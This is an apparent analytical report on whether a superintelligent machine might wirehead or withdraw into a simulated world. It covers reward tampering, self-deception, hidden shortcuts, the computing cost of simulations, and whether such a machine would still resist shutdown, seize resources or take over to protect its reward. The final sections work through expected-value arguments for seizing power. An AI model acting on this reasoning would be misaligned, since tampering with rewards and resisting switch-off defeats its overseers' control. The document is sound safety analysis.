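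The defender can also reply that it seems odd to treat safeguards as nearly impossible to specify but winning at chess as simple. To resist every clever form of cheating, a machine would need a very robust grasp of what winning at chess "really" means. If designers can give it that, they should also be able to tell it to win without causing a catastrophe and to ask when it is unsure, so alignment would be easy. If they can't specify those safeguards, they presumably can't specify "winning at chess" either, and the machine is at least as likely to hack its reward as to convert the solar system into chess computers.

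The usual response is that safeguards need to fail only once. Many developers will build many machines, and even if most of them are safe or harmlessly hack their rewards, that won't protect anyone from the exception. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the exception is likely or resolve the apparent inconsistency.

A machine can have a goal about the real world that nobody intended. A chess machine might end up wanting something that merely accompanied winning in training, such as boards piled high with microscopic pieces. Its designers would have failed to specify chess, but the machine would still have no use for a bigger number in a register, because the register isn't a pile of chess pieces. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes the same failure with smiles. Designers show a machine examples of happy people, and it behaves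 well while making people smile is the best it can do. Once it can build molecular machinery, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Greater intelligence doesn't prevent this, because a machine can know what its designers meant without wanting it. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) holds that the problem can be solved, but not simply or trivially, and recommends that machines learn human values in detail.

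The defender still has a narrower point. The standard objection describes what a machine would do if it had goals about the world, but it doesn't establish that training produces such goals. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* explicitly sets aside agents that may hijack their own reward and considers a future machine whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems end up like that.

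### When the machine's picture of the world changes

A machine with a utility function over paperclips needs a way to identify paperclips in its world model, and that model may change. In a 2011 paper, Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things that exist according to its model. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its original goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to translate the goal into the new terms before it can plan.

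Suppose a machine with the goal of making paperclips begins with a model of solid objects and later comes to describe everything as patterns in underlying fields. It might now define a paperclip as a certain arrangement of iron atoms, which would exclude simulated ones. Or it might define a paperclip by how it interacts with its surroundings, such as by gripping sheets of paper and springing back when bent. A simulated paperclip would then count, because it does the same things in a simulated office. The machine can't choose between these definitions by asking which would give it more paperclips, since the count depends on the definition. Hibbard's specifications might also allow either definition, because they can include pictures, and a rendered paperclip looks just like a photographed one.

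The problem could get worse if the machine came to suspect that its own world was a simulation. In that case, every paperclip its steelworks had made would be simulated. If those counted, the machine would need a principled reason to exclude the ones simulated in its own data centre. A designer could try to require paperclips made of the same stuff as the machine's hardware, but would also have to translate that phrase into the machine's terms. Alternatively, the machine might decide that the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many paperclips, so no plan would change the total.

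These are real possibilities for withdrawal, and the strongest in the paperclip case. But nothing steers the machine towards translating its goal into one that a simulation can satisfy. A changed ontology could just as well leave it wanting something that requires vast amounts of physical matter. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* lists identifying a goal in the machine's own ontology among the problems it does not solve.

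### When one part deceives the rest

So far the machine has been a single agent with a single goal. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong asks what happens if some of its components become much more capable than others. He divides the machine into five modules. One interprets evidence, one suggests plans, one predicts their outcomes, one assigns a value to each predicted outcome, and one makes the final decision. The values concern the real world, so the machine as a whole should be immune to wireheading.

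Suppose the decision module picks whatever the value module rates highest, and becomes very good at predicting those ratings. It could start choosing actions that make the value module give inflated ratings in future, or that rewire it to do so. The machine would then wirehead even though its stated goal was about the world. Armstrong adds that the decision module would still have a motive to protect the value module, to keep the high ratings coming.

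A commenter on the post doubted the central step, that anyone would train the decision module to raise its future ratings. The module's task is to choose the highest-rated plan available now, so later ratings should not affect its choice. The commenter also thought that mismatched components were an ordinary engineering problem, better described without the word "wireheading". This seems right for a machine with Armstrong's layout, where designers give each module a narrow task. It is less reassuring for a machine whose components emerged from training, because nobody chose what those components optimise. Armstrong offers the five modules only as an illustration and concludes that careful design should avoid the problem.

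### Goals that a simulation can meet

Some goals can be achieved inside a computer. A proof that a machine finds in a simulated world is also valid outside it. If the machine wants to have certain experiences, and is capable of having any, it can have them there. If it wants there to be many happy minds, simulated minds might qualify. Philosophers disagree about whether simulated minds would feel anything, but the machine's behaviour depends on whether its utility function counts them. In these cases the machine can achieve its goal without believing anything false, so the standard objection does not apply.

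Omohundro's chess robot is an awkward example of a machine with goals about the world, because a game of chess played in memory is as real as one played on a board. A robot that wants to win as many games as possible could play billions against a weak opponent it created, and those wins would count unless its goal specified the opponent. Yet Omohundro expects this robot to resist being switched off, to break into other computers and copy itself, and to take resources from anyone who has them. All of these would help it play more games, whether inside a simulation or outside it.

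A goal that a machine can meet inside its own computers may still take enormous resources. Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. That machine might stop once it found a proof, but a machine that wants as many happy minds as possible would have no such stopping point, because every additional computer could hold more of them.

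| What the machine's choices aim at | Does a constructed world satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| A high reward signal | Yes, but overwriting one number does the same job |
| Observations that look like success | Yes, and a short, convincing run of them may be enough |
| A high grade after any tampering | Yes, even if the machine ranks states of the world and knows the truth |
| A goal it is still learning from evidence | Possibly, if it can choose the evidence |
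| Physical objects, such as paperclips | No |
| The welfare of people who already exist | No, unless they move into the simulation and the goal still counts them |
| Knowledge of the outside world | No |
| A goal stated in terms of outdated physics | Unclear until the machine translates the goal |
| A single proof | Yes, if it has enough computing power to find one |
| As many chess wins as possible | Yes, if internal games count, but more hardware always allows more |
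| As many happy minds as possible | Yes, if simulated minds count, but more hardware always allows more |

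## Could a machine make itself believe that it has won?

A machine that wants real paperclips can be content in a simulated world only if it believes the paperclips there are real. To deceive itself about a simulation it built, it has to plan the deception, carry it out, and then forget that it did.

A machine could in principle deceive itself into believing that it has won. A deceiver knows the truth and a victim doesn't, but one mind can be both at different times. Someone who wants to miss an appointment could write the wrong date in a diary and count on having forgotten the right one by then. A machine that can edit its own memory could do the same thing more reliably, though it may have no motive to.

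### Routes to a false belief

The machine could erase its memory of the plan, building the simulation and redirecting its inputs. But a very capable machine could work out the truth again, perhaps from a gap in its logs or by realizing that machines like itself have reasons to build such worlds. The person with the diary avoids this mainly because people forget things and don't investigate. The machine would also have to delete whatever evidence and reasoning lead back to the truth, and each deletion would make it less capable. Alternatively, the simulation could hide clues as they came up, but some process would have to keep track of what was hidden, so the system as a whole would still contain the truth.

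The machine could instead edit the part of itself that turns evidence into expectations, so that it expects success whatever it observes. This wouldn't require a simulation. If the edit locked in only the belief that the machine owns every factory, that belief would conflict with its other beliefs as soon as it tried to schedule a delivery. An edit broad enough to remove every such conflict would leave the machine unable to forecast anything, so it could no longer run even simulated factories.

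The machine could instead build a successor inside the simulation, give it a false history in which the takeover has already happened, and shut itself down. The successor would have no memories of the real world to erase. But the first machine would be deceiving another machine rather than itself, and it would need a reason to do so. A paperclip machine would get no paperclips from this, and a reward-driven machine would get no reward unless its design counts the successor's reward as its own. A machine that edits itself very heavily might need such a reason too, since the result might effectively be a successor.

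### "Why stop early?"

An exchange from 2019 concerns the second route. David Manheim had suggested in a forum post that reward hacking might act as a mild safety valve, and the researcher Wei Dai had objected that a machine would defend its hacked reward. Another commenter asked, "If you're gonna wirehead, why stop early?" They thought the machine would not need to defend its reward, because it could much more easily hack its own "expectation operator", the part that computes what it expects to happen, so that it predicted a 100% chance of survival.

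Wei Dai replied that it is very easy to build a machine that wouldn't do this, because the machine only has to evaluate the edit with its current expectation operator.

Suppose a machine has fixed its reward at 1 a day and is planning for the next 100 days. It thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody will switch it off, and assumes that any shutdown would come on the first day, so it expects a total of 70. Better security would raise its chance of survival to 95% and the expected total to 95. If it instead edited its expectations, it would afterwards predict a total of 100. But it has to choose before the edit, when it predicts that the edited machine would still have only a 70% chance of surviving. It therefore expects a total of at most 70 from the edit, and less if the edited machine would stop taking precautions.

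The machine chooses the action *a* with the highest *E*₀[*R* | *a*], where *R* is the total reward it will receive and *E*₀ is its expectation at the time of choosing. Editing its beliefs would replace *E*₀ with a more optimistic *E*₁, but the machine uses *E*₀ to decide whether to make the edit.

The commenter then asked why a machine would tamper with its reward but leave its expectations alone. It would do so because tampering with the reward changes how much reward it receives. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* illustrates this with a toy grid world in which an agent gets reward for collecting diamonds, which its user wants. The agent can push a word on the grid to change the rule so that rocks earn reward instead. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the most reward by pushing the word and then collecting rocks. With, say, three diamonds and ten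 rocks, it would correctly forecast a reward of 10 for pushing the word and 3 for leaving it alone. If it left the word alone and edited its forecast to 10, it would still receive 3.

Wei Dai's answer has the same form as Yudkowsky's reason for refusing the murder pill, but it appeals to present expectations instead of present goals. Hibbard gives a similar reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict, but such reasoning depends on an accurate model, since someone who didn't know the drug was addictive might take it.

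### Where the answer fails

Wei Dai's answer assumes a machine that plans ahead, but many learning programs don't. They keep a running estimate of how much future reward each situation offers, and become more likely to repeat any action that leads to a better situation than they had estimated. Suppose the estimate is 50, and an action overwrites the program's stored estimates so that the next situation is rated 100. The program would register an improvement of 50 and become more likely to repeat the action, although it had received no extra reward. It would edit its estimates out of habit, without having compared the futures with and without the edit. This could happen only if the program's actions could change the stored numbers.

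A machine that does plan might still edit itself by accident if it doesn't realise that it is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment, so it never needs to reason about its own parts. A real machine is a physical system inside the world it models. The commenter in the 2019 exchange gave an example of how this difference could lead to accidental self-editing. A machine notices that it gets a very strong reward signal whenever a large number appears at a certain point in a program running in its surroundings. It changes the program so that the number is always large, without realising that the program is its own and the number is its expected utility.

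Some critics have gone further and claimed that an agent built on the traditional model would always be unable to understand that, for example, heat was causing errors in its memory. A forum commenter replied that "unable" is too strong. Such an agent starts without a model of itself, but it could build one. Accidental self-editing therefore seems most likely in a machine that can access its own code before it understands what that code does. A superintelligence should be past that stage. The accident also wouldn't produce the belief needed for withdrawal. A program whose expected utility always reads as a huge number has probably just stopped working, and the number doesn't make it believe that it owns any factories.

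Even a machine with a model of itself may wrongly predict the effects of editing itself. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* describes an agent that adds the values it has computed in the past to its record of observations, then looks for the most probable program that would produce the whole record. That program has to include a way of computing those values, so it gives the agent a model of its own judgement, but the model is only approximate because the agent's history and resources are limited. Judging by its current expectations, such an agent might approve an edit that speeds up its forecasting, without foreseeing that the faster version would be too optimistic.

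The remaining exception is a machine that deceives itself on purpose because its goal is about its own beliefs. One participant in the 2019 discussion asked whether there was any case of deliberate self-modification, and the others didn't supply one. A machine whose goal is to be confident that it has won would be such a case, much like Tomasik's animal that wants to feel relief. It maximises *E*₀[*E*₁[*R*] | *a*], its present estimate of what it will later expect. Because *E*₁ is part of the goal, making *E*₁ more optimistic raises the score. In the earlier example, the machine would value the edit at 100 and better security at 95.

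A machine that wants to be confident of winning behaves like one that wants to win until it can edit its beliefs, because it can't expect gathering evidence to make it more confident on average. Suppose it gives itself a 70% chance of surviving and is about to read a report that it thinks is equally likely to contain good or bad news. If good news would raise its estimate to 90%, bad news must lower it to 50%, because the average has to stay at 70%. The machine can raise its expected confidence only by improving its real chances. Designers who watched it only during this period couldn't tell from its choices which of the two goals it had.

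### Shortcuts that a machine fails to recognise

In a later forum discussion of the Lebowski argument, participants described a machine that never sets out to deceive itself. One proposed that a machine forbidden to wirehead or manipulate its perceptions would take the shortest remaining path to its goal, such as deciding that an infinite universe already holds enough paperclips. Designers could forbid that too, but they would never know whether their list of forbidden shortcuts was complete, and banning all shortcuts would also rule out the machine's most inventive solutions. Another participant summarized this as a "meta Lebowski" rule, that no superintelligent machine will bother with anything harder than hacking its reward in a way that it doesn't perceive as hacking.

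A critic in the same discussion objected that this requires doublethink, George Orwell's word for holding two contradictory beliefs at once. If the machine doesn't know that an action would hack its reward, it has no reason to consider the action, and if it does know, it rejects the action as a hack. To choose the action for the sake of the hack, the machine would have to both know and not know what the action does.

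The objection holds for a machine that deliberately looks for a hack it can hide from itself. But a machine can also find a shortcut by searching through many plans, without recognising it as one. Say it compares a million plans and overrates one in ten thousand, or 100 plans, because its test for a legitimate success has a flaw. If those 100 score higher than any legitimate plan, the machine will pick one of them, even though its test is right 99.99% of the time. It doesn't need to hold contradictory beliefs, because it believes the plan is a success.

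This makes the rule plausible for small errors, such as counting bent wire as paperclips, but much less plausible for a constructed world. To build one, the machine would have to design simulated factories and customers and a false history, and it could hardly do that without noticing that the result was a simulation. It might still mistakenly conclude that simulated paperclips count, but then it would be wrong about its goal and would not need to deceive itself about where it was.

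### People who would plug in

The closest human parallel is the experience machine, a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists offer to stimulate a person's brain to produce any experiences the person wants. While plugged in, the person thinks that everything is really happening.

Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. If pleasure were all that mattered to us, we would have no reason to refuse his experience machine. He thought we do have reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, which somebody floating in a tank is not. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

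A person who refuses for these reasons is judging the machine by their present goals, just as Wei Dai's planner evaluates an edit by its present expectations. They may believe that they would be happy inside and never discover that their experiences were simulated. Someone who knows this and still agrees to enter may care more about experiences than about the world. Neither person has to create the deception alone, because the scientists create it and still know the truth.

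Nozick assumed that people would refuse and didn't test it. Later philosophers suspected that some of the reluctance was status quo bias, a preference for the way things already are. Joshua Greene proposed reversing the choice. In his version, you wake in a white room in the year 2659 and learn that the life you know has been a program you selected forty years ago. You can leave or go back with no memory of the interruption.

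Felipe De Brigard (2010) put a reversed choice of this kind to 72 American undergraduates. He told them that they were already in the machine and asked whether they wanted to disconnect. What he told them about their real lives varied:

| What students heard about their real life | Share who wanted to disconnect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
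| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias. If contact with reality mattered above everything else, most of the students should have wanted to leave, even for a prison. But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, since about half of the students who heard nothing bad about the alternative would have given up the only life they knew. The groups were also small. If the three were equal in size, each had 24 students, which is too few to show whether a majority of people would leave, and the gap between 54% and 50% is one person.

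Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2017) tested whether people were put off by the device itself. Only 29% of their participants would use the classic experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that changed their experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their abilities. A fear of tanks and wires, or of the technology failing, may explain a good part of the refusals. But a pill may also seem less like leaving one's life behind, which could explain some of the gap between 29% and 53%. The preference for better abilities over better experiences fits Nozick's claim that people want to do things.

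Kelly Inglis (2021) asked about a machine that would give everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world, which is closer to a reward stuck at its maximum. 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future. Inglis asked about the future of humanity, not what respondents would choose for themselves, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a simulation to pure pleasure.

These answers are weak evidence about what a machine would do. They come from people imagining a choice they will never face, and small changes in the story move the results by tens of percentage points. A machine might lack some of the human traits that influence the answers, such as attachment to family or a dislike of having wires in one's head, and a machine that picks the plan with the highest expected score wouldn't have status quo bias. The experiments do make it plausible that a mind can knowingly choose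 a life of false beliefs, since more than a quarter of Hindriks and Douven's participants said they would. How common that choice would be among machines depends on the goals their training gives them, which a survey of undergraduates can't reveal.

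## How much computing power would a constructed world take?

A machine that is willing to live in a constructed world still has to run that world on physical computers. Ring and Orseau's agents had unlimited computing power, and one forum commenter wondered why such an agent would ever want to escape and get more. A real machine, however, has a limited number of processors and uses energy on every calculation.

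Whether limited computing power would restrict the world a machine can build is a separate question from whether withdrawal would limit how much computing power the machine tries to get. A machine with little hardware could be stuck in a small world and still try to get enough hardware for a much bigger one.

### What the machine would want more of

A machine that has fixed its reward at the maximum needs almost no computing power to keep it there, because the reward is one number in memory. If there is no maximum, even a machine that seeks only a higher reward has a use for more memory, because more memory can hold a larger number. In *AIXIjs*, the reward stops at about 10¹⁶ only because the software can't safely hold a larger number. If the machine could change the number format, one gigabyte of memory would hold a number with about 2.4 billion digits, and two gigabytes would hold a larger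 one.

A goal that grows with the size of the world, such as running as many happy minds as possible, has no natural stopping point. Adding detail takes even more computing power. Suppose a simulation divides space into small cubes and updates them in short time steps. Making the cubes ten times narrower in a world of the same size requires a thousand times as many cubes, and the time steps usually have to be ten times shorter too, so the work increases about 10,000 times.

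Designers could try to limit this demand for computing power with a score that levels off, such as *n*/(*n* + 1) for *n* data centres. One data centre scores 0.5, two score 0.67 and 99 score 0.99. Each new one adds less than the last but always adds something, so a maximiser keeps building unless expansion puts what it already has at risk.

Let *p* be the chance that building another data centre leads people to discover the machine and shut everything down. With the levelling-off score, the machine builds its *n*th data centre only if *n*² is less than 1/*p*. If it counts minds instead, it builds the *n*th whenever *n* is less than 1/*p*. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, the first rule stops it at 70 data centres and the second at about 5,000. At 1 in a million, the limits are about 1,000 and a million. A levelling-off score therefore limits expansion considerably, but the machine will still expand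 further if it gets better at avoiding discovery.

Another machine might want its world to last as long as possible. It has a reason to keep that world small, so that its fuel lasts longer, and a reason to acquire more fuel. A machine that adds up its reward over many steps also has a reason to acquire more fuel, even if the reward at each step is already at its maximum.

The strength of that appetite depends on the discount factor. If each step is a day and the discount factor is 0.99, the first 15 months contain 99% of the value of an endless stream of maximum rewards. Hardware that runs for 15 months is then almost as good as hardware that runs forever. With a discount factor of 0.9999, collecting the same share takes about 126 years.

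Over periods that long, the machine also has to repair its hardware, and replacing failed chips takes an entire industry. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, a single company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for etching chips. To keep its world going after its spare parts ran out, the machine would have to trade with these companies, control them or build replacements for them.

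### Why a simulated galaxy adds no computing power

A machine can't gain computing power from anything it acquires inside its constructed world, a constraint this report calls the host limit. Even if it owned a galaxy full of simulated computers, any output it read from them would be either calculated by the host hardware or made up.

The machine might ask a simulated supercomputer for the prime factors of a very large number. The host can find them, which takes at least as much work as factoring the number directly, or the simulation can display two invented numbers, which takes almost no work.

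The simulation could make a real calculation look much faster than it was. If someone inside asked a simulated supercomputer to factor a large number, the host could freeze simulated time, work on the problem for a year, and then display the factors one simulated second after the request. A host that performs 10²¹ operations per second would complete about 3 × 10²⁸ in that year, and to anyone inside, the supercomputer would seem to have done them all in a second.

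Inventing an answer can be harmless when the question is about the constructed world. If a simulated forecaster predicts rain, the simulation can make it rain. But it can't make the wrong factors of a number multiply to that number, or make an invented claim about the outside world true.

If a simulated computer gives the wrong factors of a number, the machine can easily detect the error by multiplying them. It can't quickly check an invented ten-year forecast of a real factory's performance, especially if it no longer observes the factory. A deceived machine might therefore accept false answers indefinitely, while one that knew its simulated computers only appeared to calculate would send serious questions to the host.

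The host limit matters most for a machine whose goal requires a lot of calculation. Minsky's machine, which consumes the Earth to search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would get no closer to a proof by simulating a planet of supercomputers. It could simulate a celebration of the proof with little computing power, but it would still need real processors to find the proof.

Adding detail to a simulated world would not help a machine inside it discover anything new about real physics. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving every person a simulated universe, and suggests that such a universe could, in principle, look more detailed to its occupant than reality does, with instruments that take more precise measurements. But formulas running on the host computer would generate the extra decimal places, so a machine that studied them would learn only about its own software.

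The machine also has to share the host with its world, unless it has separate hardware to think on. If it uses 90% of the host for thinking, only 10% is left for the simulation. Increasing its own intelligence could therefore make the simulation cruder while making the machine better at noticing the flaws.

### What today's hardware could run

A data centre that uses 1 gigawatt (GW) of power and performs 10¹² operations per joule can do 10²¹ operations per second. At least one data centre of that size already exists. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. Microsoft's planned Fairwater site in Wisconsin would have more than twice that capacity in 2028.

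The efficiency figure is also realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the Colossus 2 site in Memphis can perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 946 MW, or about 2.3 × 10¹² per joule. This is the theoretical peak for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and the power figure covers only computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* by default adds 40% for cooling and other overheads at sites outside the largest cloud companies, which lowers efficiency to about 1.7 × 10¹² operations per joule. If software achieved half the chips' peak speed, efficiency would fall to about 0.8 × 10¹².

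We know much less about how many operations per second it takes to run a human-like mind. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) used a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵ per mind, a 1 GW site could run a million minds, so eight billion would need about 8,000 sites. Bostrom's full range gives 800 to 800,000 sites.

Even 8,000 GW is far more than existing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 GW in late 2025, enough for some 30 million minds on these assumptions. Epoch AI's standard estimate of the total capital cost, including chips and buildings, is $38 billion per gigawatt, so capacity for eight billion minds would cost around $300 trillion.

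The energy needed also depends on how precise the arithmetic has to be. The supercomputer KAIROS in Toulouse tops the energy-efficiency ranking in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) with 7.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule. This was measured on a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers, so it isn't directly comparable with the peak 8-bit figure for Colossus 2. If a constructed world needed 64-bit calculations, perhaps to model its physics accurately, it would use about 30 times as much energy as the peak figure suggests.

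| Operations per joule | Minds on 1 GW | Power for eight billion minds |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (the round figure) | 1 million | 8,000 GW |
| 2.3 × 10¹² (Colossus 2, 8-bit peak) | 2.3 million | 3,400 GW |
| 7.3 × 10¹⁰ (KAIROS, 64-bit benchmark) | 73,000 | 110,000 GW |

These figures assume 10¹⁵ operations per second for each mind and leave out cooling.

Bostrom also estimated that simulating all human mental history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. As a rough check, 100 billion people living 50 years each would need about 1.6 × 10³⁵ operations at 10¹⁵ operations per second per mind, which falls within his range. The 1 GW site would take about 30,000 years to perform 10³³ operations and about 30 million years to perform 10³⁶.

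Bostrom considered a much larger computer, with the mass of a planet, that could perform 10⁴² operations per second. It could simulate all of that history in a millionth of a second at most. A machine with such a computer could easily run a constructed world, but it would first have to turn a planet into hardware.

### How far efficiency could improve

Better chips could run the same world using much less energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Colossus 2 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at its peak speed, roughly 150 million times as much.

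One operation may erase many bits, which would make the gap smaller. If each operation erased 100, eight billion minds would need at least 2.3 MW, and a 1 GW site could perform the operations for all human mental history in three days to nine years. The laws of physics therefore allow one building to run a population the size of humanity, although nobody knows how to make chips that come close to Landauer's limit.

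Cooling the chips lowers the limit, but if the heat has to be released into surroundings at room temperature, the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below the limit. They would have to keep or undo their intermediate results, and would still need energy to correct errors and replace parts.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of chips has doubled about every two years. Later figures from Epoch AI are less clear, because they give the same 40% annual improvement but a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to about 29% a year. Starting from the round figure of 10¹² operations per joule, efficiency would have to double 13 times to run eight billion minds at a 1 GW site. That would take about 26 years with a doubling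 every two years, or about 35 with one every 2.7 years.

Neither date is a forecast. Some of the past gains came from calculating with shorter numbers. Chips have already gone from 32-bit formats to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten the numbers further.

### Ways to make the world cheaper

Video games save computation by drawing only what the player can see. A constructed world could likewise run a simulated factory only while the machine was looking at it. When the machine returned after a week, the simulation could calculate how many paperclips the factory would have made and fill the warehouse with them. Bostrom similarly suggested that a simulation could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in fine detail elsewhere when someone looked.

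Simulating only what the machine is observing works well if it only wants to observe success, but not if it wants happy minds, because minds have no experiences while they are paused. A machine that wants its factories to develop in unexpected ways would also lose something, because nobody in an unsimulated factory can invent a better process, although the simulation can generate a story about someone who did.

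A simulation also saves less computing power when its observer is more capable. Yampolskiy proposes a Universal Turing Test, in which a person tries to tell whether their surroundings are synthetic. A simulation that passed with a human judge might fail with a superintelligence that compared millions of records and found a contradiction. For human occupants, Bostrom suggests editing the memories of anyone who notices a flaw, or going back a few seconds and running that part again. A machine that knew its world was simulated wouldn't need these repairs.

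The other inhabitants could also take less computing power. Yampolskiy allows for characters that behave like people but have no experiences. A machine that wants rivals to defeat needs only their behaviour, so it could run most of them on simple scripts and simulate in detail only the few it deals with closely. If it cares about the inhabitants' welfare, simple scripts would not be enough, because the inhabitants would need to have experiences.

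Slowing simulated time reduces the number of processors the machine needs at once. A 1 GW site could run eight billion minds at one eight-thousandth of normal speed, as long as it had enough memory to store them. If each mind took up 1,000 terabytes, the site would need eight trillion terabytes. The inhabitants wouldn't notice the slowdown, because their thoughts and their clocks would slow together.

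But it would take the site 8,000 years to simulate one year, so the energy needed for each simulated year would stay the same. If the machine slowed its own thinking to match, it would also have trouble responding to events outside. A day outside would pass in about 11 simulated seconds, which might be all the time it had to respond to a failing power supply.

The cheapest solution may be to simulate fewer minds in detail. A machine that wants to run a paperclip empire and outwit its competitors could make do with 1,000 detailed minds and scripts for everyone else. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, those minds would need the peak output of about 500 Nvidia H100 chips, less than a two-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. They would use about 1 MW at the round efficiency figure, and the facility would cost about $38 million at Epoch AI's standard cost per gigawatt. These figures exclude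 the machine's own thinking, which could easily need more hardware than its world does.

### Which versions remain cheap

For some machines, withdrawal would need far fewer resources than conquest. A machine whose goal is the highest reward a fixed format allows could use almost any computer. One whose goal is to watch itself win could run a small, selective simulation on hardware that companies already own. Neither would need a larger world to reach its goal, although both might take extra resources to protect the one they had.

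A machine whose goal was better satisfied by simulating more minds or more detail would have a reason to take over data centres and power stations, then the mines and factories needed to build more. By the definition used here, it would not have withdrawn, even if it spent all its time contemplating a simulated paradise, because it would still be pursuing its goal in the physical world.

Better hardware wouldn't keep every machine from seeking more electricity. If chips became a thousand times more efficient, a machine content with 1,000 minds could run them on about 1 kilowatt. But a machine that wanted as many minds as possible could run a thousand times as many on each power station, so it would gain even more by taking another.

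The original paperclip machine has less use for computers. One forum commenter suggested that it could fill the universe with paperclip-shaped computers that simulate still more paperclips. Another replied that making paperclips from some simpler material would probably be more efficient. The reply is right if the machine counts only physical paperclips, since building processors into them would be wasted effort. If simulated paperclips also count, computers might be a better use of the material, and the machine would take over the universe to build them.

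Yampolskiy proposes giving each person their own simulated universe. If each of eight billion people shared theirs with 1,000 fully simulated minds, the total would be about eight trillion minds, which would take about eight million 1 GW sites at one million minds per site. He cites Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster could power trillions of efficiently simulated universes. The people inside could ignore the physical world only because a superintelligence would stay outside to act as its operating system and divide its resources among the simulations.

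## Would a machine in its own world leave ours alone?

The main objection to treating withdrawal as harmless is that a simulated world runs on computers that people can switch off. A machine that wants its world to continue has a reason to stop people from doing so, and the surest way may be to take control of everything they could use against it.

In a 2019 forum discussion, David Manheim argued that reward hacking could act as a safety valve, because a machine clever enough to hack its reward has no need to become cleverer and so might never become capable of taking over. Wei Dai objected that this left open what the machine would do after the hack. If it wanted to protect its hacked reward, its operators would be a threat, and the only sure way to stop them seemed to be to take over the universe and leave no other agents in it except those on the machine's side. If it didn't want to protect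 its reward, its builders would probably shut it down and try another design.

Daniel Dewey of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that even a machine that starts out introverted may keep acquiring energy, space and time so that nobody can stop it from rewarding itself.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks predictions of this kind project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group, he points out that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. But the argument that a withdrawn machine would still interfere with our world assumes only that the machine values its own future and that people could cut that future short, not that it wants to dominate anyone.

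### Bostrom's addict

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom made a similar argument, which John Danaher summarises in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to maximise its total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Such a machine could wirehead, and Danaher compares it to a junkie, who may put great effort and ingenuity into getting the next fix. The machine would take control of all available resources to serve its reward signal. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, which means building far more than a modest-looking goal seems to require.

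Bostrom argues that setting an upper limit on the goal doesn't solve the problem. A machine told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it can always raise its chance of success a little by making more or by building a bigger computer to check. Similarly, a machine whose goal was to win one simulated war and then rest could keep checking that its victory wasn't a software error. Designers could instead tell the machine to stop at 95% confidence, but Bostrom replies that it might reach 95% by a method no human would think of.

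Danaher isn't sure what to make of the argument about certainty, because Bostrom seems to treat the risk as significant however far-fetched the possibilities become. The argument also leaves out the risk the machine takes by checking. If building a bigger computer raises the machine's confidence by one part in a billion but has a one-in-a-million chance of alarming its operators, the machine is better off not building it.

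### How far ahead the machine looks

How much a machine would risk for the sake of security depends largely on its discount factor. Suppose that a machine in its own world gets a reward of 1 at every step while it is running. At each step there is a chance *h* that somebody switches it off for good, after which it gets nothing. If its discount factor is *g*, a reward *t* steps away counts for *gᵗ*, and the machine has a (1 − *h*)*ᵗ* chance of still being there to receive it. The value of its future is therefore

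*V* = 1 + *g*(1 − *h*) + *g*²(1 − *h*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*(1 − *h*)).

Suppose the machine can cut *h* from 1% to 0.01%, perhaps by gaining control of its building and power supply. This would raise the value of its future from 9.2 to 10.0 if its discount factor is 0.9, and from 99 to 5,000 if its discount factor is 0.9999.

The difference arises because discounting affects the sum in the same way as a chance of ending at each step. A machine with a discount factor of 0.9 values the future as if it had a 10% chance of ending at every step, so an added 1% risk from people makes little difference. With a factor of 0.9999, the equivalent chance is 0.01%, and the 1% risk from people is a hundred times larger.

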